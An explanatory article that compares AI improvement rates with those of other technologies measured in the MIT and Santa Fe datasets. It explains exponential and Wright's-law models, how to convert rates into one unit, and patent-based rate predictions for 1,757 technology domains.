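# AI improvement rates compared with those of other technologies

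## What an improvement rate is and how to put different rates in one unit

A technology's improvement rate is how fast its performance, or its performance per dollar, rises each year. Researchers at MIT and the Santa Fe Institute have collected these rates for dozens of technologies. Hybrid corn is near the bottom, with yield per acre rising by about one percent a year. Optical telecommunication is at the top, with capacity per dollar that almost doubled every year between 1988 and 2002. Artificial intelligence (AI) has separate rates for the chips it runs on, its training methods, its price and the length of the jobs it can finish. Comparing these with the rates of other technologies can help show whether AI is improving faster than any technology on record or only about as fast as the fastest ones.

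Casual comparisons do not settle whether AI is improving faster than other technologies, partly because they mix units. Sam Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, while Moore's law, a rule for computer chips, meant a doubling every 18 months. He called the AI trend "unbelievably stronger". Other writers give a percentage per year or a doubling time in months. All of these figures can be converted into a single number, k.

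### The exponential model

The usual description of a technology's progress is an exponential curve:

Q(t) = Q0 exp(k(t − t0))

Here Q(t) is performance in year t, Q0 is performance in a reference year t0, and k is the improvement rate. Each year adds k to the exponent, which multiplies performance by e^k, so a constant k means a constant percentage gain per year.

Taking natural logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, ln Q(t) = ln Q0 + k(t − t0), and k is the slope of that line. Researchers measure it accordingly. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, start by choosing a measure of what buyers want from the technology, such as watts per dollar for solar power. They then collect dated values and fit an exponential to them. Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30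 technology domains*, report rates fitted only to record-breaking points, the values that beat every earlier one. A technology domain, in their usage, is a set of devices or methods that fulfil one function using one body of knowledge. Across the 30 domains the straight line accounts for between 73 and 99 percent of the variation in the logarithm of performance. (A series made up only of records cannot go down, which flatters the fit somewhat.)

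The exponential form is named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, who noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. A "generalised Moore's law" extends the idea to any technology that improves at a constant percentage rate. In *Understanding Moores Law*, Moore says that people now connect his name with nearly any exponential change in technology. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found that even beer production and offshore gas pipelines follow the generalised law, but with a much smaller k than computers.

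k is only approximately constant, though. Over long spans, information technologies have improved faster than any single exponential, and *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) suggests that Moore's law may hold reasonably well only over periods of 50 years or less. A technology's improvement rate therefore applies only to a stated period.

Farmer and Lafond work with costs, so their version of the law has a negative exponent when a technology is improving. The two versions are equivalent because performance per dollar is the inverse of dollars per unit of performance. If cost is multiplied by e^(−k) each year, price-performance is multiplied by e^k.

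### Wright's law

Theodore Wright proposed a different regularity in 1936, after studying how airplane makers' costs fell. Wright's law relates cost to cumulative production, the total number of units ever built, rather than to time. The formula is C = C0 P^(−w), where C is the cost of a unit, C0 the cost of the first one, P cumulative production, and w the strength of the effect. Each doubling of P cuts cost by the same fraction, 1 − 2^(−w), which is 20 percent when w = 0.32.

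In Moore's law, progress depends on time alone, while in Wright's law it depends on how much people build, which many economists read as learning by doing. The two laws coincide whenever production grows exponentially, as Sahal pointed out in 1979. If P = A exp(gt), Wright's formula becomes a constant times exp(−wgt), which is Moore's law with k = wg. For example, if cost falls by 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, and cumulative production doubles every three years, then cost falls by about 7 percent every year, which fits a generalised Moore's law.

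Nagy and colleagues tested Sahal's result on 62 technologies. Production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, the measured w was close to k divided by g, and the two laws forecast costs almost equally well. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, reached a similar conclusion with 51 products and technologies. The two laws give different forecasts only when the growth rate of production changes. If solar panel production suddenly grew faster, Wright's law would predict a faster fall in cost, while Moore's law would predict that cost keeps falling at the same rate.

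That case is relevant to AI because growth in the computing power of chips sold has changed pace since 2023, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field. A fast AI rate might be partly due to an unusual burst of production. Time is still the better axis for measuring the rate. In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (2014), Magee, Basnet and colleagues found that exponential trends in time held even in domains where inventive effort, counted in patents, did not grow exponentially. They judged Moore's law the better description when the data come from a succession of designs, as they do in AI series, and Wright's law perhaps more relevant to one design in one factory.

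### Converting between units

The growth factor, the number of times larger a quantity is after one year, equals e^k, so k is the natural logarithm of the growth factor. The doubling time in years is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by k. If the quantity is performance per dollar, the cost of a fixed amount of performance falls each year by the fraction 1 − e^(−k). Some sources count orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, and multiplying that number by 2.303 gives k.

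| Example | k | Growth factor | Yearly gain | Doubling time | Yearly fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | 0.012 | 1.012 | 1.2% | 58 years | 1.2% |
| Solar power | 0.095 | 1.10 | 10% | 7.3 years | 9% |
| Transistors per processor chip | 0.363 | 1.44 | 44% | 1.9 years | 30% |
| Optical telecommunication | 0.651 | 1.92 | 92% | 12.8 months | 48% |
| Any doubling each year | 0.693 | 2 | 100% | 12 months | 50% |
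| Any tripling each year | 1.10 | 3 | 200% | 7.6 months | 67% |
| Any tenfold rise each year | 2.30 | 10 | 900% | 3.6 months | 90% |

Triulzi and Magee report the rates for the four named technologies. The last column is simple arithmetic for corn and transistors, whose performance measures do not include a price.

Two dated values are enough for a rough k. Farmer and Lafond put the price of a watt of solar capacity at about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars, a fall by a factor of about 2,330 in 57 years. The natural logarithm of 2,330 is 7.75, and dividing by 57 gives k = 0.136, or an annual growth factor of 1.15. The table gives k = 0.095 for solar power, from a fit to data between 1968 and 2009. The two estimates cover different years, and an endpoint calculation uses only the first and last values, so differences of this size for one technology are to be expected.

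Percentages cause more trouble, because some papers print the continuous rate k as if it were the yearly percentage gain. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) gives the rate for optical telecommunication as 65.10 percent, and *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) gives the range across 28 domains as 3 to 65 percent annually. Both the 65.10 percent and the top of that range come from k = 0.651. This rate compounds continuously, like interest added to an account at every moment, so performance is multiplied by e^0.651, or 1.92, over a full year, which is a gain of 92 percent. The error is negligible for corn, where k = 0.012 compounds to 1.2 percent a year, but it grows roughly with the square of k, so it is largest for the fastest technologies, which are the ones AI has to be compared with.

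An AI quantity that triples each year improves about 1.7 times as fast as a technology with the published rate of 65 percent. In the same unit, the natural log of the yearly improvement factor, the two rates are 1.10 and 0.651. Their doubling times also differ by a factor of 1.7. Expressing the tripling as a 200 percent gain and comparing that with the published 65 percent would make AI seem three times as fast, because the two percentages are in different units.

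Comparing percentages that follow different conventions can reverse the order of two rates. Farmer and Lafond describe the doubling of transistor counts every two years as an annual rate of about 40 percent, which is a compounded gain and corresponds to k = 0.35. Barry and colleagues list processor chips at 36.30 percent, which is k = 0.363, or a compounded gain of 44 percent. The processor chip rate is therefore slightly higher, although its listed percentage is lower.

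Yearly percentage falls in cost are also misleading. They can't exceed 100 percent, so fast rates of improvement look similar even when they differ greatly. A price that drops by 90 percent a year has k = 2.30, while one that drops by 99 percent a year has k = 4.61.

Altman compares a tenfold fall in the price of AI every 12 months (k = 2.30) with Moore's law, which he gives as a doubling every 18 months (k = 0.46). On those figures, AI would be improving five times as fast. Optical telecommunication has improved faster than Moore's law, and AI's rate would be about 3.5 times as high as that. This is still a large ratio if the tenfold figure is sound and if a falling price for AI is comparable to rising capacity per dollar in a cable.

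### Improvement and scale-up

The comparison could use five measures of AI. Computing power per dollar is the number of operations per second that a dollar's worth of hardware can perform. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so it rises when models reach the same capabilities with less computation (Epoch AI, *AI software progress*). The price of a fixed capability is the lowest price a customer can pay to use a model that achieves at least a given score on a benchmark, a standard test. The task horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that an AI agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates it by fitting a curve to each agent's results on tasks with known human times. Training compute is the total number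 of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

All five have grown exponentially for some years, but training compute is a quantity of input, so its growth can't be charted on the same terms as improvements in corn and solar panels. Growth that comes from using or buying more of something is scale-up. For example, a utility that builds a second solar farm beside the first doubles its output of electricity, but the panels are no better than before. Improvement means that each unit or each dollar achieves more. Basnet and Magee use the word "intensive" for performance in this second sense, such as energy per cubic centimetre.

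A single series often combines improvement in the technology with growth in the resources used. Epoch AI attributes the growth of training compute to developers running more chips in parallel, training for longer, and using more powerful and cost-effective chips. Only the better chips are an improvement in the technology. The logarithmic rate makes these contributions easy to separate, because when two quantities multiply, their values of k add. For example, if a solar panel buyer's budget doubles every year (k = 0.693) while watts per dollar improve at k = 0.095, the capacity bought each year grows at k = 0.788, a factor of 2.2. Budget growth accounts for nearly nine tenths of that rate.

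Most of Triulzi and Magee's 30 measures divide by cost, weight or volume, but some don't. The aircraft measure is passenger-miles per hour, which rises when a manufacturer just builds a bigger plane, and the LED measure is light per lamp. Task horizons also aren't divided by what the developer spent on training or what the user spent on running the agent, so a longer horizon may reflect better methods, a larger budget or both.

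Some measures of AI have no k. The model applies only to quantities for which "twice as much" is meaningful, such as hours of work or dollars. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results into one score, doesn't qualify because its zero point is set by convention. Epoch AI reports the index's growth in points per year, and that growth has no k even if it is steady.

### Upper tail and outlier

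Even when rates are in one unit, "faster than any technology on record" can mean that a technology is in the upper tail, the fastest few members of a distribution of improvement rates, or that it is an outlier. An outlier's rate is too high to be explained as the fastest member of the same distribution. Some technology has to come first in any list, so ranking first does not by itself make a technology an outlier. In Triulzi and Magee's list, the upper tail is optical telecommunication at 0.651, wireless transmission at 0.504, magnetic resonance imaging at 0.475 and memory chips at 0.432.

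To pool their data, Nagy and colleagues assume that each technology is one draw from an ensemble, which is close to the idea of a common distribution. A widely spread ensemble will occasionally produce a very high value, and the expected maximum rises as researchers measure more technologies. A new record alone is therefore weak evidence that a technology comes from outside the ensemble. A technology with k = 0.70 would top the list of 30 but still be close to optical telecommunication. One with k = 3, more than four times the present maximum, would be much harder to explain as chance, though how much harder depends on how quickly the tail of the distribution thins out.

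## The datasets of measured rates

The two main collections of improvement rates come from MIT and the Santa Fe Institute. The published MIT set covers 30 technology domains and measures performance, such as the energy a battery stores per kilogram. The Santa Fe data record unit costs, such as the price of a watt of solar capacity, and the version that researchers cite most for its rates covers 66 technologies. A technology that doubled its performance per dollar every year (k = 0.693, growth factor 2) would be the fastest-improving in the MIT set and the second fastest in the Santa Fe set, behind DNA sequencing.

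### How the MIT researchers chose domains and metrics

Christopher Benson and Christopher Magee searched scientific articles, magazines and industry reports for long series of performance data on as many technologies as they could find. Their dataset covered 28 technology domains and 71 metrics. Members of the same group later added permanent magnets and hybrid corn. Triulzi and Magee published the series for all 30 domains, with 398 observations, or about 13 per domain.

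Technologies with the same function can belong to different domains. Incandescent bulbs and LEDs both produce light but rely on different physics, so they count as two domains, with rates of 0.045 and 0.362 (growth factors 1.05 and 1.44). Electrical and optical telecommunication are separate for the same reason. Combining them would have made the switch from metal wires to glass fibre look like a sudden acceleration within one series. AI series often continue through changes of method, so they may contain jumps that would count as the start of a new domain under the MIT approach.

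The group also assembled a set of US patents for each domain, to help explain why some technologies improve faster than others. Benson and Magee selected the patents by combining two classification systems. For milling machines, they took every patent classified in both US class 409 and international class B23C. They found no statistically significant correlation (0.33) between the number of patents in a domain and its improvement rate. The number of citations a domain's patents receive within three years was a much better guide, with a correlation of 0.76, and the group later used patent citations to predict rates for technologies that nobody has measured.

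Most domains have several plausible metrics (the first 28 domains had 71 between them), but the published set has only one per domain. The choice can change k considerably, because some metrics multiply several qualities. For 3D printing, the metric is printing speed times build volume, divided by layer thickness, machine size and cost. The k values of these qualities add, so the rate of 0.376 for 3D printing is the sum of five rates. Optical telecommunication (data rate times distance, per dollar) and magnetic resonance imaging (resolution and speed, per dollar) combine three qualities each. The fastest domain with a single-quality metric is wireless transmission, measured by throughput, at 0.504. AI measures usually include only one or two qualities, so the fastest domains on the MIT list are a fairly demanding standard for them.

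The researchers fitted k only to the record-breaking points. If the best battery in one year stored 100 watt-hours per kilogram and later models stored 120, 110 and 150, the fit would leave out the 110, since one worse battery doesn't mean the technology has gone backwards. But years without a new record add no points either, so a technology that has stalled can keep the rate from its faster years. The aircraft series, for example, ends in 1975, so its k of 0.122 describes aviation only up to that year.

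Where a series was long enough, the researchers also preferred points from after 1976, to match the period covered by their patent data. The table below gives the number of points and the years for each full series, so some of the fits use fewer points than it lists. Magee and colleagues screened the fits for the original 28 domains using the share of variation explained and two statistical tests. All 28 did well, but fewer than half did when the number of patents replaced time as the variable.

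| Domain | k | Growth factor | Metric | Points | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | 0.012 | 1.01 | Yield per acre | 20 | 1996–2015 |
| Electric motors | 0.031 | 1.03 | Power per kilogram | 11 | 1881–1993 |
| Milling machines | 0.034 | 1.03 | Power and accuracy | 6 | 1939–2012 |
| Incandescent lighting | 0.045 | 1.05 | Light per dollar | 9 | 1883–1990 |
| Permanent magnets | 0.048 | 1.05 | Energy per volume | 18 | 1917–2008 |
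| Combustion engines | 0.057 | 1.06 | Power per kilogram | 24 | 1896–2002 |
| Batteries | 0.070 | 1.07 | Energy per kilogram | 13 | 1970–2004 |
| Flywheels | 0.090 | 1.09 | Energy per kilogram | 7 | 1975–2003 |
| Wind turbines | 0.092 | 1.10 | Watts per dollar | 8 | 1970–2011 |
| Solar power | 0.095 | 1.10 | Watts per dollar | 35 | 1968–2009 |
| Superconductors | 0.095 | 1.10 | Critical temperature | 7 | 1970–1995 |
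| Aircraft | 0.122 | 1.13 | Passenger-miles per hour | 12 | 1926–1975 |
| Electrical telecommunication | 0.143 | 1.15 | Data rate per dollar | 10 | 1858–1983 |
| Fuel cells | 0.144 | 1.15 | Kilowatts per dollar | 5 | 1970–1996 |
| Capacitors | 0.146 | 1.16 | Energy per kilogram | 9 | 1970–2005 |
| Electrical power transmission | 0.149 | 1.16 | Power times distance | 10 | 1889–1983 |
| Cameras | 0.156 | 1.17 | Sensitivity | 11 | 1987–2008 |
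| Photolithography | 0.240 | 1.27 | Throughput and accuracy | 11 | 1962–1986 |
| Optical storage | 0.271 | 1.31 | Megabits per cubic centimetre | 15 | 1981–2004 |
| Genome sequencing | 0.293 | 1.34 | Base pairs per dollar | 7 | 1970–2004 |
| Magnetic storage | 0.319 | 1.38 | Megabits per cubic centimetre | 23 | 1970–2003 |
| Electronic computation | 0.330 | 1.39 | Computations per second | 19 | 1943–2007 |
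| LEDs | 0.362 | 1.44 | Light per lamp | 15 | 1972–2009 |
| Processor chips | 0.363 | 1.44 | Transistors per chip | 12 | 1972–2006 |
| Computed tomography | 0.367 | 1.44 | Resolution and speed | 13 | 1971–2006 |
| 3D printing | 0.376 | 1.46 | Speed, size, precision and cost | 5 | 1991–2006 |
| Memory chips | 0.432 | 1.54 | Transistors per chip | 20 | 1959–2007 |
| Magnetic resonance imaging | 0.475 | 1.61 | Resolution and speed per dollar | 6 | 1980–2006 |
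| Wireless transmission | 0.504 | 1.66 | Throughput | 15 | 1970–2009 |
| Optical telecommunication | 0.651 | 1.92 | Data rate times distance per dollar | 13 | 1988–2002 |

The median rate is about 0.15 (growth factor 1.16), so a typical domain takes nearly five years to double its performance. A few fast domains raise the mean above the median. Benson and Magee put the mean at 0.23 for the first 28 domains, with a standard deviation of 0.17.

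No domain has a rate between 0.156, for cameras, and 0.240, for photolithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips. Of the 13 domains above this gap, seven store, transmit or process information. Others depend on chips or similar manufacturing, so the technologies most closely related to AI are mostly in the fast group. One slower information technology is electrical telecommunication, which improved at only 0.143 over a record that runs from the telegraph era to 1983.

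Some of the fastest rates are based on few data points. Magnetic resonance imaging, which has the third-fastest rate, has six points over 26 years, and 3D printing has five over 15 years. Solar power has 35 points. Ten of the 30 series have fewer than ten.

### The Santa Fe Performance Curve Database

Béla Nagy and his collaborators built the Performance Curve Database from research articles, government reports and market research. For the 62 technologies in their 2013 paper, they required a product to keep the same functional unit throughout the period and to have at least ten consecutive years of data on both cost and production. A product first sold in 2020 couldn't meet the ten-year requirement until about 2030.

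Farmer and Lafond took most of their data from this database, added a few other series and removed near-duplicates, which left 66 technologies. They chose technologies mainly because data were available. The chemical series stop abruptly, for example, because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Series lengths vary from eight years for sorbitol, a sweetener, to 79 years for American milk.

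Farmer and Lafond wanted to study technologies that improve, so they used a one-sided t-test at the 10 percent level to check whether each cost had fallen by more than chance would easily explain. Fifty-three technologies passed. The 13 that failed include crude oil, whose cost rose slightly, and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose at a logarithmic rate of 0.13 a year. The result depends on how much a cost fluctuates as well as how fast it falls. Brazilian ethanol failed with k = 0.05 because its price varied widely from year to year, while sodium passed with k = 0.01. Dropping the 13 changes the median rate only slightly, from 0.06 for all 66 technologies to 0.07 for the remaining 53.

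Farmer and Lafond also calculate k differently from the MIT group. They average the yearly changes in the logarithm of cost, which in the notation used here gives

k = (ln C1 − ln CT) / (T − 1)

where C1 is the cost in the first year, CT the cost in the last, and T the number of yearly values. The costs in between cancel out when the changes are added up, so they affect only the estimate of how noisy the series is. An unusual first or last year therefore matters a lot. In an 11-year series, a final price 20 percent above the trend lowers k by 0.018, about a quarter of the median rate in this set.

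| Technology | k | Growth factor | Years of data | Standard deviation of yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | 0.02 | 1.02 | 79 | 0.02 |
| Beer (Japan) | 0.03 | 1.03 | 18 | 0.05 |
| Cars (US) | 0.08 | 1.08 | 21 | 0.05 |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 1.11 | 34 | 0.15 |
| Polyester fibre | 0.12 | 1.13 | 13 | 0.10 |
| Laser diodes | 0.36 | 1.43 | 13 | 0.29 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 0.45 | 1.57 | 37 | 0.38 |
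| Transistors | 0.50 | 1.65 | 38 | 0.24 |
| Hard disk drives | 0.58 | 1.79 | 20 | 0.32 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 2.32 | 13 | 0.83 |

Of the 53 technologies in the set, only those in the last five rows have a k above 0.12. Farmer and Lafond place 39 of the 53 in the chemical sector, which includes metals such as aluminium. Without that sector, the median k hardly changes, at about 0.075, but the share of technologies above 0.12 rises from five in 53 to five in 14. Whether AI improves faster than 90 percent of technologies therefore depends heavily on how many chemicals are in the comparison.

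Technologies that improve faster also have noisier costs. Farmer and Lafond fit a straight line in which the standard deviation is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the improvement rate k. They suggest that technology investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast improvement amplifies fluctuations. In either case, the fastest rates, which matter most for judging AI, tend to be the least certain.

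Another weakness of unit costs is that the unit can change. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is nearly the same product as it was decades ago, although making it cleaner and safer has added to its cost. Television sets have become much better, but the database records only the fall in their price. Farmer and Lafond wanted to correct for such changes but judged the work prohibitive, and dropping every doubtful series would have left them with little data. The rates for consumer goods therefore probably understate improvement. An AI price series that holds the benchmark score constant avoids some of this problem, so AI could appear to improve faster relative to televisions or cars than it would if both measures adjusted for quality.

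### Which law forecasts costs best

An improvement rate is most useful if it describes a lasting trend. Nagy and colleagues tested whether trends lasted by hindcasting, or forecasting years whose outcome is already known. For each of the 62 cost series, they fitted a formula using only the data before a given year, forecast the later costs, and recorded the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs.

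Nagy and colleagues tried six formulas, including Moore's law, Wright's law and a version of Wright's law with a one-year lag. Goddard's formula relates cost to annual production, on the theory that savings come from larger scale. The other two are Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's, which combines Wright's law with Goddard's formula, and Nordhaus's, which combines Wright's law with Moore's. Nordhaus's formula fitted past data well, but its forecasts had large and erratic errors, a sign of overfitting, so Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final ranking.

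Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's formula was less accurate over short horizons, while Moore's law and the combination of Wright and Goddard lost some accuracy over long ones. For all five formulas, the square root of the logarithmic error grew by roughly 0.025 with each additional year forecast. In the later test by Lafond and colleagues, when either Wright's or Moore's law gave too high a cost, the other usually did too, by a similar amount.

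Nagy and colleagues also found that forecasting errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the formulas. This suggests that, in a comparison with AI, the choice of technologies matters much more than the choice between Moore's and Wright's laws. However, the database had too few cases in which production stopped growing exponentially to compare the two laws under those conditions.

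### Choosing between the two sets

Several technologies appear in both collections, so their rates can show how much the choice of measure matters.

| Technology | MIT metric | MIT k (growth factor) | Santa Fe k, from unit cost (growth factor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | Watts per dollar | 0.095 (1.10) | 0.10 (1.11) |
| Wind turbines | Watts per dollar | 0.092 (1.10) | 0.04 (1.04), Denmark only |
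| Memory chips | Transistors per chip | 0.432 (1.54) | 0.45 (1.57) |
| Processors and transistors | Transistors per chip | 0.363 (1.44) | 0.50 (1.65) |
| Hard disks | Megabits per cubic centimetre | 0.319 (1.38) | 0.58 (1.79) |

Solar power has almost the same rate in both because both sets divide by dollars. Hard disks became cheaper much faster than they became more compact, so a buyer interested in price and an engineer interested in size would report very different rates for the same product. Even two measures of cost can disagree, as they do for wind turbines, when the data come from different places and years. (DNA sequencing has a wider gap than any of these, with 0.293 in the MIT set and 0.84 in the Santa Fe set.)

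The best dataset to use depends on the AI measure. The Santa Fe costs are the natural comparison for the price of a fixed capability, since they also track what buyers pay for one unit of something. They are also more suitable for computing power per dollar than they might seem, because the MIT metric for electronic computation is operations per second, which doesn't include cost. The length of tasks an AI agent can complete doesn't involve price, so only the MIT set has comparable measures, such as the throughput of wireless links.

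The datasets also differ in whether they include only record values. The price of a fixed AI capability is the lowest price on offer, so it forms a series of records, like the data behind the MIT rates. The Santa Fe series also include years in which costs rose. Comparing AI's lowest prices with average costs for chemicals or solar modules could somewhat overstate AI's relative rate of improvement, particularly over short periods.

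At moderate rates, a technology's rank depends heavily on the dataset. A technology with k = 0.20 (growth factor 1.22) would improve faster than 17 of the 30 MIT domains but faster than 48 of the 53 Santa Fe technologies. One with k = 1 (growth factor 2.72) would rank first in both sets. The MIT set is therefore the stricter test of whether AI improves faster than a typical technology, although the highest single rate is in the Santa Fe set.

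### Software and AI

None of the 30 MIT domains or 66 Santa Fe technologies is a kind of software. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) estimate that the domains with reliable measurements, just over 30 at the time, account for less than 15 percent of US patents. Calculating a rate requires substantial measurements over a long period, and they name software and clinical medicine as large fields in which researchers have rarely, if ever, collected them.

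Both collections contain hardware similar to AI's, but neither contains other software to compare with AI's training methods. This gap matters because part of AI's progress comes from better algorithms. If most software improves quickly, AI could look exceptional only because the collections leave out the technologies most like it. But many programs may have improved slowly without anyone measuring them, in which case AI could be exceptional even among software.

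Benson and Magee considered whether the domains they hadn't studied might change their results. They randomly split their 28 domains into two groups of 14, repeated this ten times, and found that the strongest links between patents and improvement rates also appeared in the smaller groups. This is good evidence that the links don't depend on just a few of the domains. But every group came from the same 28 domains, so the test can't show how fast unmeasured technologies improve. They acknowledge that they could not fully answer the concern.

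The published rates don't include AI, and the MIT data on related hardware are old. The series for processor chips ends in 2006 and the one for electronic computation in 2007, so neither covers the specialised chips that current AI models run on. The series for optical telecommunication, which has the highest rate in the MIT data at 0.651, ends in 2002.

The Oxford researchers who use the Santa Fe data have more recently concentrated on forecasting methods and the spread of technologies. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of research on performance curves at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking and sets out an agenda for more. Its main addition is a synthesis of the statistical models that turn past costs into forecasts. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) introduces a database of 120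 mature technologies and mentions AI among the transitions that diffusion forecasts could inform. Diffusion typically starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. A technology can spread quickly without becoming better or cheaper, so these diffusion curves can't supply values of k to compare with AI's.

AI's own rates come mainly from separate groups, such as Epoch AI and METR, which choose their own metrics and time periods.

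## Rates predicted from patents for 1,757 technologies

Nobody has measured improvement rates for most technologies, including most software, but nearly all of them have patents. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, used US patents to predict a rate for each of 1,757 technology domains. They predicted that at least twenty software domains improve more than twice as fast as optical telecommunication, the fastest of the 30 domains with measured rates in the MIT set. If they are right, a very high rate for AI would be less unusual than the measured rates suggest.

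The study exists in two versions with slightly different numbers. The top rate is 228.8 percent a year in the 2020 preprint and 216 percent in the revised version, *Technological Improvement Rate Predictions for All Technologies*, published in *Research Policy* in 2021. As in the group's other papers, these percentages are 100 times k, so the top rates correspond to k = 2.288 and k = 2.16, or growth factors of 9.9 and 8.7 a year.

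### Sorting patents into domains

The researchers automated the method Benson and Magee used for the measured domains, which selects the patents that belong to both a given US class and a given international class. US classes group inventions mainly by what they do, and international classes group them by the knowledge they draw on, so an overlap between the two fits the definition of a domain.

The researchers paired each of the 439 US patent classes with each of the 648 international ones and counted the patents assigned to both classes in each of the 284,472 pairs. The data covered 5.08 million patents granted between January 1976 and June 2015. More than half of the pairs had no patents in common.

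Some of the other overlaps could be accidents of classification, so the researchers calculated how many patents two unrelated classes would share by chance. Their patent application for the method, *Systems and Methods to Estimate Rate of Improvement for All Technologies* (2024), gives an example. The US class for image projectors has 9,282 patents and the international class for electrical switchboards has 5,147. About nine patents would be in both classes by chance, but only two are, so the pair doesn't count as a domain. The US and international classes for internal combustion engines share 20,575 patents, compared with about 430 expected by chance.

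Many patents fall into several overlaps, so the researchers assigned each patent to the largest one it belonged to. They then dropped every overlap with fewer than 100 patents. The remaining 1,757 domains contain 97.2 percent of the patents. According to the application, the more than 10,000 discarded overlaps may include important emerging technologies.

### Measuring centrality

Patents cite earlier patents, and the citations form a network. A patent's centrality is the number of citation chains that run through it. If three chains lead into a patent and four lead out, 12 chains run through it. Central patents connect many earlier inventions with many later ones.

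Raw centrality is not a fair way to compare patents, because citation habits differ between fields and older patents have had more time to be cited. The researchers therefore shuffled the network's citations 1,000 times and compared each patent's real centrality with its centrality in the shuffled networks. They then ranked the results among patents of the same year on a scale from 0 to 1, so a patent that scores 0.9 is more central, after this adjustment, than 90 percent of that year's patents. A domain's score, X, is the average for its patents three years after they were granted.

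Singh and colleagues suggest two reasons why central domains might improve faster. These domains may benefit more from advances in other technologies, or other technologies may make more use of them because they are improving quickly. Either way, the prediction works as long as the link between centrality and improvement is the same in fields that nobody has measured.

Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, had already compared centrality with other predictors, such as citation counts. Using the patents available in each year up to 2015, they repeatedly drew half of the 30 measured domains at random, fitted a regression to them, and used it to predict the rates of the other half. The most reliable predictor was the centrality of the patents that a domain cites. Singh and colleagues switched to the centrality of the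 domain's own patents, which is simpler to compute and fits almost as well.

### Turning centrality into a rate

The last step is a regression on the 30 measured domains, with the natural logarithm of k as the outcome and X as the only predictor. The result is

k = exp(6.22X − 4.97) × c

where c is a modest correction for converting a fitted logarithm back into an ordinary rate. Leaving c aside, a domain with X = 0.5 gets k = 0.16 (growth factor 1.17), and one with X = 0.7 gets k = 0.54 (growth factor 1.72). Because X is in the exponent, a small difference in centrality makes a large difference to the predicted rate. An increase of 0.1 multiplies k by about 1.9.

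Centrality accounts for 62 percent of the variation in the logarithm of k across the 30 domains. For domains left out of the fitting, the correlation between predicted and measured rates is about 0.72, according to TechNext's *Every technology domain has a measurable rate of improvement*. (TechNext is the company the researchers founded to sell forecasts based on the method.) Squaring 0.72 gives 0.52, so centrality explains roughly half of the variation in those domains. That is impressive for a method that uses no performance data on the technology in question, but any single prediction could still be far off.

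### How the predicted rates are distributed

Most of the predicted rates are low. In the preprint, the average is 19.19 percent (k = 0.192, growth factor 1.21), and 82.7 percent of domains are below 25 percent (k = 0.25, growth factor 1.28). The slowest domain, mechanical devices for removing hair and wrinkles, improves at about 2 percent. Robotics is close to the average at 18.5 percent, according to a *Wall Street Journal* summary quoted in Supply Side Liberal's *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* (2021).

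In the preprint, 201 domains, or about one in nine, exceed 36.5 percent (k = 0.365, growth factor 1.44), the rate the researchers use for integrated circuits. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* gives this threshold in a caption but quotes Magee as saying it is 42 percent, which fewer domains would exceed. Magee says the domains that improve faster than integrated circuits depend mostly on software and algorithms.

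The twenty fastest domains in the preprint are all related to software, with rates from 142.1 to 228.8 percent (growth factors 4.1 to 9.9). In the published version, the fastest is "Dynamic information exchange and support systems integrating multiple channels". The economics blog Supply Side Liberal notes that the ten fastest domains seem closely related to each other, while the slowest twenty are much more varied. The top of the list may therefore contain fewer independent examples of rapid improvement than it appears to.

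As among the measured domains, the number of patents in a domain is only weakly related to its rate.

Counting the domains above a given rate is a more accurate way to place a high AI rate in this distribution than reading its percentile off a smooth curve, because the fitted curves are inaccurate at the top. The preprint fits a lognormal curve, meaning that the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve. Under that curve, about five domains would be above 142 percent, but the preprint's own table has twenty. The patent application fits a different curve, with a longer upper tail, to the domains' centrality scores. Converted into rates, that curve puts between 20 and 30 domains above 142 percent, which is about right, but it also puts more than ten at or above 228.8 percent, where there is only one.

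### Testing the fastest predictions

Triulzi and Magee published measured and predicted rates side by side for the 30 domains used in the regression. Their predictions use the earlier version of the predictor, which is the centrality of cited patents.

| Domain | Measured k (growth factor) | Predicted k (growth factor) |
|---|---|---|
| Optical telecommunication | 0.651 (1.92) | 0.375 (1.45) |
| Wireless transmission | 0.504 (1.66) | 0.425 (1.53) |
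| Magnetic resonance imaging | 0.475 (1.61) | 0.343 (1.41) |
| Memory chips | 0.432 (1.54) | 0.454 (1.57) |
| Processor chips | 0.363 (1.44) | 0.436 (1.55) |
| Electronic computation | 0.330 (1.39) | 1.02 (2.77) |
| Genome sequencing | 0.293 (1.34) | 0.124 (1.13) |
| Permanent magnets | 0.048 (1.05) | 0.179 (1.20) |
| Hybrid corn | 0.012 (1.01) | 0.048 (1.05) |

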